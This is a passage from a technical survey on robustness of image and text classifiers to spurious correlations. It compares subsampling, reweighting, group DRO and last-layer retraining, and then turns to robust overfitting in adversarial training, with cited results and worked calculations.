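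The memorization account explains why extra capacity stops doing harm, but not why it helps. A balanced dataset, though, is close to the ordinary case, in which Belkin and colleagues found that larger models had lower average error. Subsampling still raises average error. In the 2019 experiments, a ResNet50 trained on all of CelebA had an average error of about 5%, less than half that of the subsampled network, although the two networks also differ in architecture. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using large models and using all the data. Both lower average error, but low worst-group error seemed to require giving up one of them.

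### Subsampling in a tuned comparison

Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling with other well-tuned methods. The table shows its worst-group test accuracy and how far, in percentage points, that accuracy is from those of resampling and group DRO.

| Dataset | Subsampling | Compared with resampling | Compared with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.1 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| CelebA | 85.6 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
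| MultiNLI | 68.9 | −0.7 | −9.1 |
| CivilComments | 71.8 | −0.2 | +1.9 |

Only the 9.1-point deficit on MultiNLI is larger than the variation between runs. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of MultiNLI's 206,175 sentence pairs, less than 5%. But resampling did no better, so the loss of data can't fully explain the gap.

The methods differ much more without regularization. With the default weight penalty and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average over the four datasets, while resampling and group DRO lost 10 to 12. Subsampled networks also kept their worst-group accuracy during long training runs, whereas the accuracy of the other two methods peaked early and then declined. We would expect this if the weights gradually lose their effect on networks trained on all the data.

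Subsampling was also less sensitive to how the researchers chose the settings and the stopping point. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, subsampling lost 10.4 points, group DRO 14.9 and resampling 17.2. The loss for subsampling is still large, so it still needs group labels in the validation data.

They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass over its data compared with 33 for resampling. But each pass covers much less data, and the best subsampled runs sometimes needed many more passes. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled run took about 175 passes over 224 pictures, or 39,000 pictures, while the best resampling run stopped after three passes, or 14,000 pictures. On CelebA, subsampling did process fewer pictures, about 45,000 compared with a million.

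Subsampling worked badly when it balanced the classes instead of the groups. Its mean worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for resampling the classes equally. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that class subsampling can discard most of the worst group by chance. It also leaves the spurious correlation in place. In Waterbirds, it would keep about 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, and only about 56 of those would be on water, so 95% would still be on land.

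They also point out that resampling with early stopping resembles subsampling, because training ends before it has used every majority example. They estimate that the best CelebA run, which they say stopped after three passes, had used only 44% of the majority. If the majority is the dark-haired people, their formula seems to give 44% after one pass and about 83% after three. Their list of best settings has that run stopping after about six passes, which would raise the share to 97%. The resemblance is therefore probably weak on CelebA. It is closer on Waterbirds, where three passes use about 64% of the landbirds on land, most of them only once or twice.

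### How a larger group moves the boundary

The memorization explanation depends on a spurious feature and on a model with many noise features. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows that extra majority examples can harm a max-margin classifier even when neither is present.

Suppose there is one input feature, and both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The majority class is centered at −4 and the minority class at 4, so the best boundary is at 0. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest majority example and the lowest minority example. The more examples a class has, the further its most extreme one tends to lie from the class center. With 10,000 majority examples, the highest is on average about 3.9 above the class center, close to −0.1. With 100 minority examples, the lowest is about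 2.5 below the class center, at 1.5. The max-margin boundary therefore sits near 0.7, on the minority's side, and about 0.04% of new minority examples fall on the wrong side of it, compared with 0.003% at the best boundary.

If we discard majority examples until 100 remain, both classes extend equally far on average. The boundary then varies around 0, typically by about 0.3, and the minority error is usually much lower. The discarded examples had made the boundary vary less but had shifted it away from 0.

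This depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class instead follows a uniform distribution of width 1, its examples can't lie beyond a fixed edge. The most extreme of 100 examples is within about 0.01 of that edge, so 9,900 more examples can extend the class by no more than that. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that for such distributions, subsampling has at least as much error as ERM with probability at least roughly 1/16, so it can't be guaranteed to help.

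With spurious groups, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. In the model of Chaudhuri and colleagues, the center of a group is $y\mu+a\psi$, where $y$ is the label, $a$ the attribute, $\mu$ the core direction and $\psi$ the spurious one. Within a class, the centers of the majority and minority groups are $2\|\psi\|$ apart. Having more examples can make the majority group extend farther from its center than the minority group does. If this difference exceeds $2\|\psi\|$, the majority examples surround the minority examples, so no minority example is near the boundary and the classifier converges to the one learned without the minority groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error in this case. If the difference is negligible compared with $\|\psi\|$, ERM converges to the classifier that ignores the attribute.

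The condition is easier to meet when the spurious feature is weak, because a strong one puts the two groups too far apart for one to enclose the other. In the paper's Gaussian example, if each minority group has 100 examples and each majority group 10,000, the theorem applies only when the classifier's weight on the spurious feature is less than about 12% of its weight on the core feature. The large gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore probably need another explanation, such as the difficulty of memorizing examples. In this model, the classes must also lie further apart as the dataset grows, or no linear classifier would separate them.

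They refitted only the final layer of a fine-tuned ResNet50, using a subsample with equal groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The results were almost the same with only four combinations of the network's features, which together accounted for about 99% of the variance. They also plotted the strongest combination and found that the groups did not look uniform. This is compatible with their theory, but also with many other explanations of the gain.

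### How much the majority examples can add

Even when the majority examples do no harm, they may contain little information about the minority. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) study how well any algorithm can do, whatever its loss function or implicit bias. They measure excess error, the difference between a classifier's test error and the lowest achievable one, on test data with equal numbers from both groups. The minimax excess error is the smallest worst-case excess error, over data distributions, that any algorithm can achieve.

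In their first setting, the groups are the two classes. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the density of each class changes at most as fast as the input. They prove that the minimax excess error is at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. To choose the right label for an input, an algorithm has to know which class is denser there. Unlimited majority data would reveal one density exactly and tell it nothing about the other.

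A simple subsampling method achieves the same rate. It discards majority examples until the classes are equal, divides the interval into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins, and gives each bin its more common label. With $K$ bins, the densities can change by up to $1/K$ within a bin, and random variation in the counts adds an error of about $\sqrt{K/n_{\min}}$. These two quantities are equal when $K = n_{\min}^{1/3}$, which gives an excess error of at most a constant times $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

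In the second setting, the relation between input and label is the same in both groups, but the groups have different inputs. The majority examples can then help wherever the inputs overlap. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap $\tau$ as one minus the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so it is 0 if the groups share no inputs and 1 if they are identical. The minimax excess error is at least

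$$\frac{1}{200\,\big[(2-\tau)\,n_{\min}+\tau\,n_{\text{maj}}\big]^{1/3}},$$

while the method with subsampling still achieves a constant times $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$. The expression in brackets acts as the number of useful examples. The table shows it for 100 minority and 1,000 majority examples, along with the largest factor by which a better algorithm could reduce the error, apart from constants.

| Overlap | Useful examples | Possible improvement over subsampling |
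|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 290 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 650 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1.8 |

Subsampling is therefore close to optimal when the overlap is well below $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, which is 0.1 here. Chatterji and colleagues consider the overlap needed to beat it unrealistic for real datasets. But the threshold falls as the imbalance grows. With a ratio of 62 to 1, an overlap of 1.6% is enough for the majority samples to begin to help.

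They tested the prediction on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and training with importance weights and early stopping. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats changed it little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio gained less than 2 points over adding dogs alone. Group DRO gave similar results.

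These worst-case theorems show that an algorithm without further knowledge of the data isn't guaranteed to beat subsampling, and Chatterji and colleagues conclude that methods should exploit the structure of the particular shift. On CIFAR-100 with imbalanced classes, they list 59.5% for the best published method and 53.1% for subsampling. The lower bound is also very small. With 56 minority examples, it guarantees an excess error of only 0.04 percentage points, so it is useful mainly for showing the rate at which error falls.

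### When weighting does better

Discarding data should be a mistake if a model can't fit all its training examples, because the weights then keep their effect. *Thumb on the Scale* calculates the size of that mistake for two classes with normally distributed features. The class centers lie at a distance $s$ on either side of the origin, the noise has variance 1, and a linear classifier trains with squared loss and no penalty. As before, $\pi$ is the share of the smaller class and $\delta$ the number of features per example. With the weight that equalizes the two class errors, both are

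$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\delta}{4\pi}+\frac{\delta}{4(1-\pi)}.$$

When $\pi=0.2$, $\delta=0.2$ and $s=2$, the balancing weight is 7, as in the previous section. Reweighting with it gives a $\Delta$ of 0.3125 and an error of $Q(1.597)$, or 5.5%. Subsampling makes the classes equal but keeps only a share $2\pi$ of the examples, so $\delta$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5 and an error of $Q(1.333)$, or 9.1%.

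| Method | Error on the smaller class | Error on the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 (the class ratio) | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Subsampling gives the smaller class almost no improvement over training without weights here. It removes the bias towards the larger class, but the classifier is much noisier because it learns from only 40% of the data. *Thumb on the Scale* describes the weight of 7 as strongly outperforming the class ratio, but the worst-class error falls by only 0.2 points, while the error on the larger class rises by 1.4 points. In this example, keeping the data matters much more than finding the exact weight.

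The difference between weighting and subsampling grows with the number of features per example.

| Features per example | Balancing weight | Error with that weight | Error with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 13.0 | 8.4% | 17.9% |

The formula for the weight stops applying when $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, which is 0.4 features per example here. At the same value, the subsample has as many features as examples, so the classifier can barely fit all of them. Error is typically highest at this point, as Belkin and colleagues found for networks, and a weight penalty would probably lower it. Some of the disadvantage of subsampling in the last row therefore comes from training without a penalty.

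In an experiment with pictures of deer and horses, the smaller class had 17% of the examples, so the limit on the ratio of features to examples was 0.34. With about 9 features that mattered and 20 examples, the ratio was 0.45, and the two classes' errors were still unequal at a weight of 60. The paper counts only the combinations of features that account for 99% of the variance. This rule is rough, and a different one would give another weight.

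The balancing weight also overcorrects when the classes are far apart. In the example above, when $s$ exceeds about 3.6, an unweighted classifier has a lower worst-class error than one with a weight of 7. Both errors are below 0.2% in that range, so the choice matters little.

### Unlimited, inseparable and separable data

Whether subsampling or reweighting works better depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the model, and on whether the model can fit all the data.

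| Regime | Group weights | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data for a model of fixed size | Correct the imbalance with the usual inverse-frequency weights | Gives the same classifier |
| Limited data that the model can't separate | Work, but have to exceed the class ratio | Balances the errors but makes both higher |
| Data that the model can separate | Lose their effect as training continues | Removes examples that the model would have to fit |

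A large network trained until it fits everything belongs in the last row, and the results without regularization are consistent with this. A strong weight penalty or early stopping should move the same network into the middle row, where weighting should outperform subsampling. But in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments with regularization, subsampling and resampling performed about the same, averaging 78.8% and 78.4%.

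One possible reason is that these networks have few features that matter for the task. *Thumb on the Scale* counted between two and nine in its experiments, all with a ResNet34. With four such features, even a Waterbirds subsample of 224 pictures has fewer than 0.02 features per example, a ratio at which the two methods hardly differ in the calculation above. However, that calculation describes a linear classifier on fixed features, and training all of a network's layers can also change the features.

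## Whether the fault lies in the features or in the last layer

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. When a network fits every training picture but misclassifies new waterbirds on land, the fault could lie in either part. The earlier layers may have memorized the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize the birds, in which case no last-layer weights could do much better on new pictures of this kind. Or the features may describe the birds well, and the last layer may give them too little weight relative to the background.

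If the features are bad, the network must be trained differently from the start. But if only the last layer is at fault, an ordinary ERM network already has adequate features, and group DRO would fail because it sets the last layer's weights using examples that the network has already fitted.

### What the features contain

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the features were at fault by removing the image backgrounds. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds with ERM. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%. When they removed both minority groups from the training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images but was still 94% on gray ones.

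They also found that the network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive score means the network predicts a waterbird. A waterbird adds 1 to the score and a landbird subtracts 1, while water adds 2 and land subtracts 2. A waterbird on land then scores −1 and a landbird on water scores 1, so the network gets both wrong. If the last layer reduced the background's contribution to ±0.5, the scores would be 0.5 and −0.5, and both would be right.

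Waterbirds is weak evidence that a network learns the core feature from skewed data, because the ResNet50 had already trained on other photographs. Before it had trained on Waterbirds, its features gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% with a new last layer fitted to balanced data. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached 6.9% with ERM and 53.9% with a new last layer. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training pictures, a network trained from random weights reached 39.8% with its original last layer and 85.0% with a new one.

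Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a network from random weights and then fitted a logistic regression to its features, using balanced data. At 95% and 99%, this classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained without the top half.

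At 100% correlation, the network got every image in its worst group wrong. The logistic regression still did well on digits and clothes but not on cars and trucks. As a control, a network was trained only on the zeros and ones, and its features were used to classify the bottom half. Accuracy was 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The network trained on whole images did clearly better only on digits, with 99%. A network may therefore need at least a few exceptions in its training data to learn a core feature that is hard to learn.

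### Retraining the last layer

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting, takes these steps:

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels, group weights or early stopping.
2. Run held-out pictures through the network, save their features and rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
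4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression to these features. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random samples and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. They choose it on half of the validation set and then refit on the whole set. On Waterbirds the balanced sets contain about 500 pictures. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

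| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The group DRO figures are the same as those published by Sagawa and colleagues and, for CivilComments, by Idrissi and colleagues, so they come from tuned and regularized runs. Last-layer retraining matches them except on MultiNLI, where it is 3 points lower. Its average accuracy across the datasets is 0.7 to 4.9 points below ERM's. Unlike group DRO, it needs group labels only for the validation set. Once the features are saved, fitting a last layer to 1.2 million images takes minutes on one graphics processor.

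This result suggests that the fault in the ERM networks lies mostly in the last layer. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, a later study by Izmailov and others found that ERM features are highly competitive with those that group DRO learns. If so, most of group DRO's advantage over ERM comes from better last-layer weights, and when it fails in a large network, the main reason is that it doesn't find those weights.

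### Why held-out data matter

Once the network has fitted its training images, almost no loss remains for the group weights to scale. On held-out images, the same last layer makes mistakes, and its loss on the small groups is large. Training the layer on those images with the groups balanced can therefore change its parameters.

The features of the training pictures are also misleading, because as the network memorizes the 56 waterbirds on land, it moves their features to places where new waterbirds on land do not appear. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the two strongest combinations of features and found this shift between training and test pictures of the small groups, but not between held-out and test pictures.

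They used a third version to separate this effect from that of the amount of data. They removed the small groups from the network's training data, then used the removed examples to retrain the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Training data, small groups already seen by the network | Training data, small groups new to the network | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
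| CelebA | 80.7 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 58.0 | 66.5 | 70.1 |

Keeping the small groups out of the first stage gained about 8 points on CelebA and CivilComments, even though the network then learned its features without them. It made no difference on Waterbirds. Group DRO trains every layer on the same examples throughout, so it has no held-out examples for training the last layer.

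Training the last layer on held-out data doesn't guarantee that its training loss stays above zero. ResNet50 has 2,048 features, so a last layer can probably fit 500 pictures exactly. Without the $\ell_1$ penalty, worst-group accuracy was still 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the gain over ERM. The rest probably comes from using features of pictures that the network has not memorized and from equal group sizes, which remove the advantage of relying on the background.

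*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that last-layer retraining keeps some of its benefit without group labels. Retraining with balanced classes was a strong baseline, and holding out part of the training data for it could raise worst-group accuracy substantially. The paper leaves open why this works when the held-out part has the same spurious correlation. One possible reason is that held-out examples that break the correlation still have a high loss, so they pull the weights towards the core feature, whereas those the network has already trained on no longer do.

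The paper also proposes fine-tuning the last layer on the held-out examples where the trained network and an early-stopped network disagree. This performed almost as well as deep feature reweighting, but used no group labels and needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data. An early-stopped ERM network gets most exceptions wrong, so disagreement may be a rough way to find them.

### Correcting only the classifier or its threshold

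Menon and others had already studied this kind of repair in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation: Friend or Foe?* (2021). According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Menon and others retrained the classifier or corrected its decision threshold on a subset of the training data. A threshold correction leaves the features unchanged, as logit adjustment does, and also leaves the last layer's weights unchanged.

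In the earlier example, a waterbird on land scores −1 and a landbird on water scores 1. Any single threshold low enough to classify the first as a waterbird also classifies the second as one, so moving the threshold helps one group at the other's expense. Separate thresholds of −2 on land and 2 on water would classify all four groups correctly, but using them requires knowing the background of each new picture, whereas reducing the weight on the background does not. A single threshold is more useful on CelebA, where only one of the four groups is small.

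Kirichenko and colleagues compared several repairs that change different amounts of the classifier. These are the worst-group accuracies.

| What changes | Data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaling factor per class | Training, classes drawn equally | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Whole last layer | Training, groups drawn equally | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Whole last layer | Validation, groups drawn equally | 89.2 | 67.7 |
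| Whole last layer, deep feature reweighting | Validation, groups subsampled | 92.9 | 88.3 |

A single factor per class did worse than the unchanged ERM network, which suggests that the reliance on the spurious feature lies in the individual weights. Moving from training to validation data gained more than 11 points on each dataset. The last row also differs from the one above it in its fitting procedure, so we can't credit the whole 20-point gain on CelebA to subsampling.

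### Where the features fall short

Some evidence does point to the features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, then tested it on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Retraining raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network from scratch on the altered pictures raised it to 81.4%. The last layer can only use features that the network has, and ordinary training had apparently produced too few that describe shape.

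Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network can also compute a useful feature in an earlier layer and discard it before the last one. They fitted a classifier to selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This limits the claim that last-layer features are enough, but it doesn't show that the network failed to learn the useful features, because the classifier uses features from an already trained network.

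Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining more of the network on the small balanced set did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA when they retrained the last block of layers from scratch, and 35.6% and 77.8% when they retrained all layers. A few hundred images are enough to retrain the last layer but not to relearn the features.

### When group DRO beats last-layer retraining

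In the 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared the two methods where data are scarce. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares** has synthetic images in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling** has a watermark whose opacity predicts whether the person smiles.
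- **CelebA Blond** is a smaller version of the usual hair-color task.
- **Camelyon17** contains tissue images with or without breast cancer metastases, and the color cast shows which hospital made them.
- **Follicles** contains ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, for which size is a misleading clue.

For every dataset except Follicles, they made a symmetric version, in which both classes have a small group, and an asymmetric version, in which only one class does. Each version has 800 training images, with eight in each small group, and 200 validation images, with two in each small group. Follicles has at least 93 training images per group. They trained one ResNet18 per dataset from random weights and then applied every method to that network.

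For last-layer retraining, Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the existing last layer on a balanced subset of the network's own training images, without a penalty. The subset had 32 images, except for Follicles, where it had 372. Group DRO updated all layers using all the training images, with a weight penalty that worked best at 0.1, a thousand times the usual value. For both methods, they used the true group labels and kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy averaged over groups.

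Delzer and Bender also tested a method that generates new images by changing each picture just enough to flip the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained on balanced data, checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the new picture to the training set with its old label. Many of these pictures fall into the small groups. They then fine-tuned only the last layer on the enlarged set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for all the methods.

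| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Generated images, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
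| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 63.4 |

Group DRO beat last-layer retraining on seven of the nine datasets. Its lead was smaller in accuracy averaged over the groups, where it won on five datasets and had a mean of 71.3%, compared with 68.8% for last-layer retraining. The differences on the two Blond datasets are within sampling error, because the test set has only 165 images from the smallest group. Last-layer retraining converged within a few passes over the data, while group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand. No run took longer than two hours.

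These results don't contradict those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Delzer and Bender gave last-layer retraining no held-out data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. On Follicles, the network's accuracy on the retraining images was 81.6%, and last-layer retraining did well. Delzer and Bender expected held-out data to improve the results but used only the training images so that every method had the same data.

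Group DRO gains little in large networks because the training loss vanishes, and this also made the method meant to repair them ineffective. Group DRO faced the same problem here because it too started from a trained network. Delzer and Bender attribute its lead to updating every layer and using all the training data. The strong weight penalty may matter as much, because it restores some of the training loss. Group DRO's success here is therefore not evidence that it works in a network that keeps fitting its training data perfectly.

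Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may represent more clearly. But in their own experiments on Squares, fine-tuning only the last layer with generated images raised worst-group accuracy on the symmetric version from 1.8% to 88.3%, so the biased network's features must have contained the square's brightness. The 32 memorized images were more likely the obstacle. On asymmetric Camelyon17, however, generated images left worst-group accuracy lower than in the uncorrected network, and Delzer and Bender could not determine why.

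## Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Group DRO is not the only worst-case objective that a large network can satisfy on its training data and still fail on new data. Adversarial training has a similar problem. It prepares a classifier for small, deliberate changes to its inputs, because altering the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice can make an ordinary network mislabel it. At each step, it perturbs every training picture so as to raise the loss as far as a fixed limit allows, and then trains the network on the perturbed pictures:

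$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\theta;(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)).$$

$\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, usually either every $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$ or every $\delta$ whose Euclidean length is at most $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the common limit of 8/255 lets each one change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

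Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss of any group, while adversarial training minimizes the average of each example's highest loss under the allowed perturbations. Adversarial training gives every example a weight of $1/n$, however high its loss, so it gives small groups no special protection. It amounts to ERM on a dataset that the attack regenerates at every step.

Finding the exact worst perturbation for a neural network is usually impractical, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random perturbation, moves every pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit:

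$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,y))\Big).$$

With a limit of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The test error under attack is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after such an attack.

### The best and the final network

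Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, were the first to study systematically what happens when adversarial training runs to the end. They trained residual networks on SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and measured test error under attack throughout training. The table gives the lowest error and the average over the last five epochs.

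| Dataset | Limit on the perturbation | Lowest error | Final error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | length 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | length 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | length 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
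| ImageNet | length 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The error rose in every case while the training error under attack kept falling, a pattern Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. The ImageNet increases are the largest but also the least certain, because these runs continued training published models and their error fluctuated widely. With the per-pixel limit, the standard deviation of the error over the last five passes was 8.9 points.

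Error on unperturbed test images often doesn't reveal robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, it fell slightly, from 13.9% at the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error to 13.4% at the end of training. Someone who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have kept training, just as someone who tracked only average accuracy would choose the converged group DRO models.

The timing of robust overfitting depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues divided the rate by ten after 100 passes through the training data and again after 150. The error under attack dropped shortly after the first cut, reached its minimum and then climbed. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves with the same rise, but none reached as low an error as the sudden cut. On SVHN, where they started with a rate ten times lower, the rise began before any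 cut. This suggests that small updates are enough to start the rise, probably because they let the network fit its training images more closely.

One schedule seemed to avoid robust overfitting, but only if training ended at the right time. The learning rate rose and then fell over 50 passes through the data, and the network, trained with a single-step attack, ended at an error of 53.2%. A 200-pass run with the same kind of attack reached 53.7% at its best. Longer versions of the schedule overfitted again.

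### Early stopping against newer algorithms

An earlier checkpoint can be much better than the final one, so a comparison between algorithms can depend on which checkpoint each researcher kept. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images, had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and the field considered this a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% with the best checkpoint of a plain run, using the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They conclude that early stopping could match the gains of almost all the recent algorithms.

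Both figures come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, which favors whichever run fluctuates more. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop training. The ResNet18 checkpoint chosen this way had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. Selection on the test set therefore explains very little of the gain.

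### How far the parallel with group DRO goes

Group DRO and adversarial training both lower worst-case training error without a matching drop in test error, and stopping early helps in both. The reasons differ partly between the two methods.

Group DRO trains on the same images throughout, whereas adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against the current network. An image that the network fitted at one step can therefore be perturbed into a harder one at the next, so the network has to fit a region around each image instead of a single point.

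For the same reason, zero loss on clean data doesn't imply zero loss under attack. In group DRO it does imply zero worst-group loss, because every group consists of training examples. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give the corresponding bound for squared loss. If a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and its average clean training loss is $\hat R_0$, its training loss under perturbations of length up to $\rho$ is at most

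$$\Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\Big)^2.$$

Even when $\hat R_0=0$, the bound is $L^2\rho^2$, and a model can reach it. Suppose a linear model correctly outputs 0 at a training input and its output changes by 10 per unit of distance. A perturbation of length 0.05 moves the output to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25.

A network with zero loss under attack also has zero clean loss, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations. The networks that reach zero loss in adversarial training are therefore a subset of those that do so in ERM, usually a much smaller one. In group DRO and ERM, by contrast, the same networks reach zero loss.

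Even when it overfits, adversarial training produces a more robust network than ERM does. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes the robustness of ordinarily trained networks as negligible, while the overfitted CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues still classified 48.6% of the test images correctly under attack. On CelebA, by contrast, fully trained group DRO and ERM models had the same worst-group accuracy.

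Model size also has a different effect in adversarial training than under the reweighted objective, where worst-group error rises with size. When Rice and colleagues widened their networks, test error under attack peaked and then fell, and larger networks had lower best and final errors. The final error was still higher than the best error at every size, so extra training time hurt even though extra capacity helped.

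Only the last of the three claims about group DRO has a counterpart in adversarial training. The adversarial and ERM objectives don't have the same minimizers, and adversarial training doesn't reach the ERM solution. But a network that fits all its perturbed training images does worse on perturbed test images than one that fits them less closely.

### Noisy labels

Noise in the training labels is the simplest explanation for robust overfitting, because fitting a wrong label leaves a flaw in the model that an attack can find. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a version of this for regression, where the label is a smooth function of the input plus random noise and the attack can move a test input by up to $r$.

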